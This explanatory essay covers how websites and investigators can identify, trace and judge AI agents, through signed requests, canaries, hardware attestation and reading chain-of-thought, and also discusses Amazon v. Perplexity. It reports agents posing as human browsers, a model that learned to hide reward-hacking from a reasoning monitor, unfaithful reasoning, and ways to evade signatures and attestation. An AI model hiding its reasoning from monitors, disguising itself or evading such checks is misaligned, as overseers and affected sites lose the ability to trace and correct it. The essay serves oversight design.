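In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, which can be as small as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone who deals with the system could use the identifier to look up information attached to it. They model this on aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. They think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people.

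*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A pharmacy could use such an identifier to block one misbehaving agent without blocking the deploying company's other agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues suggest attaching certifications to the identifier, or a system card, which is a document about a model and how its developer tested it.

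The number also has to work as an identifier outside the operator's own systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique only within one organization's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The pharmacy needs a global identifier, which the operator can match to its own records.

An agent could easily copy another agent's identifier, so an identifier is of little use without proof that the sender is entitled to it. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

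### How an agent signs a request

Browsers already identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send any string it likes. A protocol called Web Bot Auth adds cryptographic proof. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describe how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
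2. Before sending a request, the agent's software puts together a short text containing the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the published keys, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the signature and the address of the keys along with the request.
4. The site gets the public keys from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks whether one of them fits the signature.

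Only someone with the private key could have made a valid signature. If the pharmacy recognizes the company that owns the address, it knows which company's service sent the request and whom to call.

An attacker can get around these signatures in several ways. A basic signature covers the name of the site but not the page, so anyone who intercepts one signed request can reuse the signature for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and operators can also sign the page address. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its list and wait for sites to refresh their copies. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

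### Who signs in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Six explicitly presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The company behind one agent, BrowserUse, advertised that the agent could browse "like a human".

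Larger companies have since begun to sign requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs some requests from its Google-Agent. According to Search Engine Journal, Google also advised sites to keep using older checks such as internet addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 without announcing it, but few requests carried a signature at the end of that month.

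Two weeks later, Southern (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Muse sent most of the agent traffic one security firm observed. The busiest agent the firm saw had therefore only just started signing its requests.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. Under the schedule in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was to send the main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the protocol was still a draft in September.

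### Known sender, unknown purpose

Suppose the pharmacy confirms that the agent belongs to a large AI company. That company's agents work for millions of people, and Cloudflare complains in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that websites see the intermediary but no longer see the user. An agent sent by a patient and one sent by a competitor would carry the same valid signature. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish that the agent is benign or that anyone has authorized the request.

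An authenticated agent identity doesn't establish that an AI is involved, because an ordinary script can use one, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They tested a kind of reversed CAPTCHA, in which the site writes a short report from facts it has generated and asks a question about the report. A language model can usually answer, but a simple script can't. Eight models answered correctly 96.5 percent of the time overall. In a separate test with 720 shopping visits by 12 people, six types of bot and three types of agent, classifiers told the three groups apart with an average accuracy of 95.8 percent.

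These methods could help a site turn away low-effort spam. But an intruder using a language model would pass the reversed CAPTCHA too, and a script could call a language model just to answer the question.

An agent can also declare its purpose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents state their identity, the user they represent and their intent in the headers, the lines of information sent with every web request. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign such a line. The signature makes it hard for the operator to deny the statement later, but a data thief can sign the words "price comparison" as easily as a shopper can. In Jervis's terms, the declaration is a signal. Being caught lying would damage a well-known company's reputation, but an operator that registered its address yesterday has no reputation to lose.

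Even honest declarations of purpose need a shared vocabulary, because two sites may understand "research" differently. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter (2025) excludes that vocabulary from the group's scope, along with reputation scores and identifying a bot's end user.

Cloudflare wants operators to declare what their bots are for. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that combine purposes such as search and AI training, so site owners can't tell why a bot came. Cloudflare has an interest in this complaint because it sells tools for controlling such bots, but the complaint is fair. A declaration would only partly solve the problem, because a company that has copied a page for its search engine can use the same copy to train a model, and the site's owner couldn't tell.

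### Records that only the operator has

The pharmacy's logs contain the agent's requests, but the user's instructions are in the logs of the operator or the model's vendor. To use those, the pharmacy has to find the right company, persuade it to search its logs, and trust the result.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. A site the agent visits plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the canary to its model, and the model's vendor can then search its records for the canary to find the account running the agent. Nobody has to register agents beforehand. In tests with real agents, canaries made of unusual words worked almost every time when nobody tried to remove them. Because a hostile operator could filter out unusual words, the researchers also built canaries into the meaning of the text.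 These survive paraphrasing, and removing them makes the agent worse at its task.

A canary identifies an account but does not reveal what the account holder wanted. The vendor would also have the account holder's instructions, which are much better evidence of the purpose than anything in the pharmacy's logs. The method fails when the operator runs a downloadable model on its own computers, because there is no vendor to ask.

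Vendors have good reasons not to hand their logs to everyone who complains. The logs may contain other customers' conversations, and a competitor could fake a complaint to learn what someone's agent was doing. An independent investigator could read the logs for the pharmacy, much as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI, but would still depend on what the company recorded. Daily log fingerprints, like those suggested for uncrewed boats, would reveal only edits made after each fingerprint was taken.

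### Proving which software is running

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check what software a remote computer has loaded. When a program starts, the computer calculates a fingerprint of its code, and a chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider compares this fingerprint with that of a published or audited version. The two won't match if even one character of the code has changed, which would help an observer notice an overnight software update.

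This could tell the pharmacy that an agent is running an approved program with its safeguards switched on. But the fingerprint doesn't cover what a user later types into the program. The spies who deceived Claude in 2025 were using the real model, so even a perfect attestation would not have exposed them.

A dishonest operator could also run the approved program on one machine and send its requests from another. Engineers can prevent this by having the approved program create the signing key and never release it, so that a signed request must have passed through that program. But the operator still owns the machine, and in October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracts the attestation keys of some Intel chips, using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 worth of equipment. An operator with such a key can sign a false fingerprint. Attestation is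 therefore more reliable for detecting an outsider's tampering with an honest company's software than for detecting deception by a government that controls its own data center.

For a neural network, a matching fingerprint shows which model is running, but nobody can read from it what the model will do.

### What the maker wants its model to do

Some makers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024. These documents can help observers interpret an incident. If a specification prohibits models from entering systems without permission and an agent breaks into one, the maker probably didn't intend the break-in. A fault or misuse by the operator is then more likely, unless the maker wrote the document to hide its real aims.

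A specification describes the model its maker is trying to build, but training doesn't reliably produce that model. Outsiders can test how close the maker came, but a clean record doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that never breaks in during 1,000 tasks that tempt it to do so could still break in on up to about 0.3 percent of similar tasks. At 10 million such tasks a day, that would be up to 30,000 break-ins a day.

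The test results also apply only to the version the outsiders tested. The agent at the pharmacy may be a prototype, or an operator may have retrained it or given it extra instructions. Attestation would help by showing that the model at the pharmacy is the one that passed.

### Asking the agent

The pharmacy could ask the agent what it is doing. The answer is weak evidence, because an operator can tell the agent to lie and may also have lied to the agent. The chain of thought, which is the text many models write while working through a task, is stronger evidence. The pharmacy normally can't see it, but an investigator with access to the vendor's records might be able to.

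Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reveals what led the model to its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

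Those models are now old, and answering a quiz is very different from breaking into a network. But suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that something hidden influenced an agent, and that the agent would mention such an influence a quarter of the time. If the agent's reasoning contains no such mention, the estimate drops only to about 16 percent. An admission, such as a written plan to steal passwords, is much more informative, because an agent with an innocent task has little reason to write one.

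Observers can catch a lot of misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a second model look for two common ways of cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught 95 percent of cases when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then trained the first model not to write down suspicious thoughts, and it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. An outsider who reads a transcript with no sign of cheating would need to know whether the developer had trained the model this way, and usually can rely only on what the developer says.

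*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing down the steps, where hiding its plans was expected to be difficult. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether the reasoning is faithful from whether a reader can use it to spot misbehavior. An investigator mostly needs the second, because an agent may leave out half of its reasons and still write enough to show that it knew it was breaking in.

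### Telling those affected

All these tools work only if someone has noticed the agent. A duty to notify would be meant for cases like the Medicare breach, in which nobody at the agency had noticed it.

Existing laws mostly require incidents to be reported to government bodies rather than to the owner of the system that an agent entered. Under the EU's data-protection law, an organization that holds personal data normally has 72 hours to report a breach to a regulator, but it can't report a breach it hasn't found. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but such a report may never reach the owner of the affected system.

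A more useful rule would require the operator to tell that owner directly, within days of finding out. The notice should include the times of the agent's actions, the internet addresses it used and any passwords it took, because the owner can compare these with its own logs. It should also include the agent's instructions, although the owner would have to take the operator's word for those unless an investigator could see the records.

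Spies will ignore the reporting rule, and a careless company might avoid having to report accidents by not looking for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and heavy fines for whatever a review turns up would discourage other companies from reviewing theirs. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring reviews and punishing a late report more severely than the accident.

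### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity decided not to send a user-agent string identifying when a user had switched on the AI agent. Such a string would have let Amazon block the agent.

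Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the company had disguised its assistant, Comet, as a human user. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge relied on the main federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law.

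An appeals court put that order on hold and overturned it on August 4. The federal law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, explained that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity and gets instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject that reading.

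Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for now, and the lawsuit returns to the district court.

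The ruling does not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. The judges decided only what "access" means on the facts of this case. They left other legal claims open and noted that Amazon can still set conditions for its users in its terms of service.

Amazon knew whose account each order came from because the user had logged in, but it had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was clicking. Perplexity had a commercial reason to leave this unclear, since an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. An observer who took the agent's failure to identify itself as a sign of theft would have been wrong.

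### Privacy and small developers

People may have good reasons for not wanting an agent to identify itself. Someone who uses an agent to buy medicine may not want every pharmacy to recognize that agent. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a key to an individual and prefer keys that stand for a company or product. But if a site can identify only the company, it may have to block all of that company's customers to stop one.

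*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's compromise, a scrambled code called a hashed user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. This is fairer to the agent's other customers, but a site could use a lasting code to follow one customer from visit to visit. If several sites received the same code, they could combine what they knew about that customer.

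*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets sites admit the bots they want, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. That would suit a site whose main worry is overload, but a pharmacy investigating a theft would still not know who was responsible for the bot. It seems reasonable to let agents read public pages anonymously and to ask for identification when they log in, spend money or request private records.

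Small developers can afford a pair of keys and a web page, although the IETF group acknowledges in its charter that the new methods could burden both bots and websites. The larger problem for small developers is that few people have heard of them. A website's operator may accept signatures from Google and Meta but refuse equally valid ones from unfamiliar developers.

If sites admit only signers they already know, a few companies could decide whose agents get to use the web. Cloudflare says more than 20 percent of the web sits behind its network, and it also helps write the signing standard and sells tools for blocking bots. A site could instead let an unfamiliar signer in at a low rate and raise the limit as it behaves well. Signatures make this possible because they let the site recognize a returning operator.

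### What a missing signature means

Hostile operators can leave their agents' requests unsigned. *FP-Agent* (2026) argues that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from an unsigned request. This is nearly true while few agents sign, but if most harmless agents signed, a missing signature would be some evidence that an agent is harmful.

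Suppose 1,000 agents visit the pharmacy in a month, 20 of them hostile. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unsigned agent is hostile in several situations:

| Situation | Unsigned harmless agents | Unsigned hostile agents | Chance that an unsigned agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmless agents sign, no hostile ones do | 931 | 20 | 2% |
| 95% of harmless agents sign, no hostile ones do | 49 | 20 | 29% |
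| 95% of harmless agents and half of the hostile ones sign | 49 | 10 | 17% |
| Sites block signed agents, so only half of the harmless ones sign | 490 | 20 | 4% |

In the second situation, an unsigned agent is still probably harmless, but the pharmacy can take mild precautions, such as asking for a signature, slowing the agent down or keeping it away from customer accounts. If the pharmacy is wrong about the agent, a shopper has to wait or order by hand, which is much less serious than firing on a survey boat.

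The calculation assumes that the pharmacy already knows the visitor is an agent, but people don't sign their requests either. If the pharmacy can't tell agents from people and has 10,000 human visitors as well, the chance that an unsigned visitor is hostile is only 0.2 percent, even when 95 percent of harmless agents sign. Meunier and Major's rule is sound for that pharmacy. A site has to recognize agents by their behavior before it can learn anything from a missing signature, and this is harder when an agent is built to browse like a human.

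In the third situation, hostile operators have responded by signing with newly registered addresses. The pharmacy has 941 signed agents, ten of them hostile. It can be more cautious about a signature from an address with no history than about one from an operator it has dealt with for years.

Websites can cause the fourth situation themselves. If they use signatures mainly to block agents, harmless operators will do what Perplexity did and stop announcing their agents, and sites will again learn very little from a missing signature. A site that wants to learn more from missing signatures has to make signing worthwhile, for example by giving signed agents faster access or fewer challenges.
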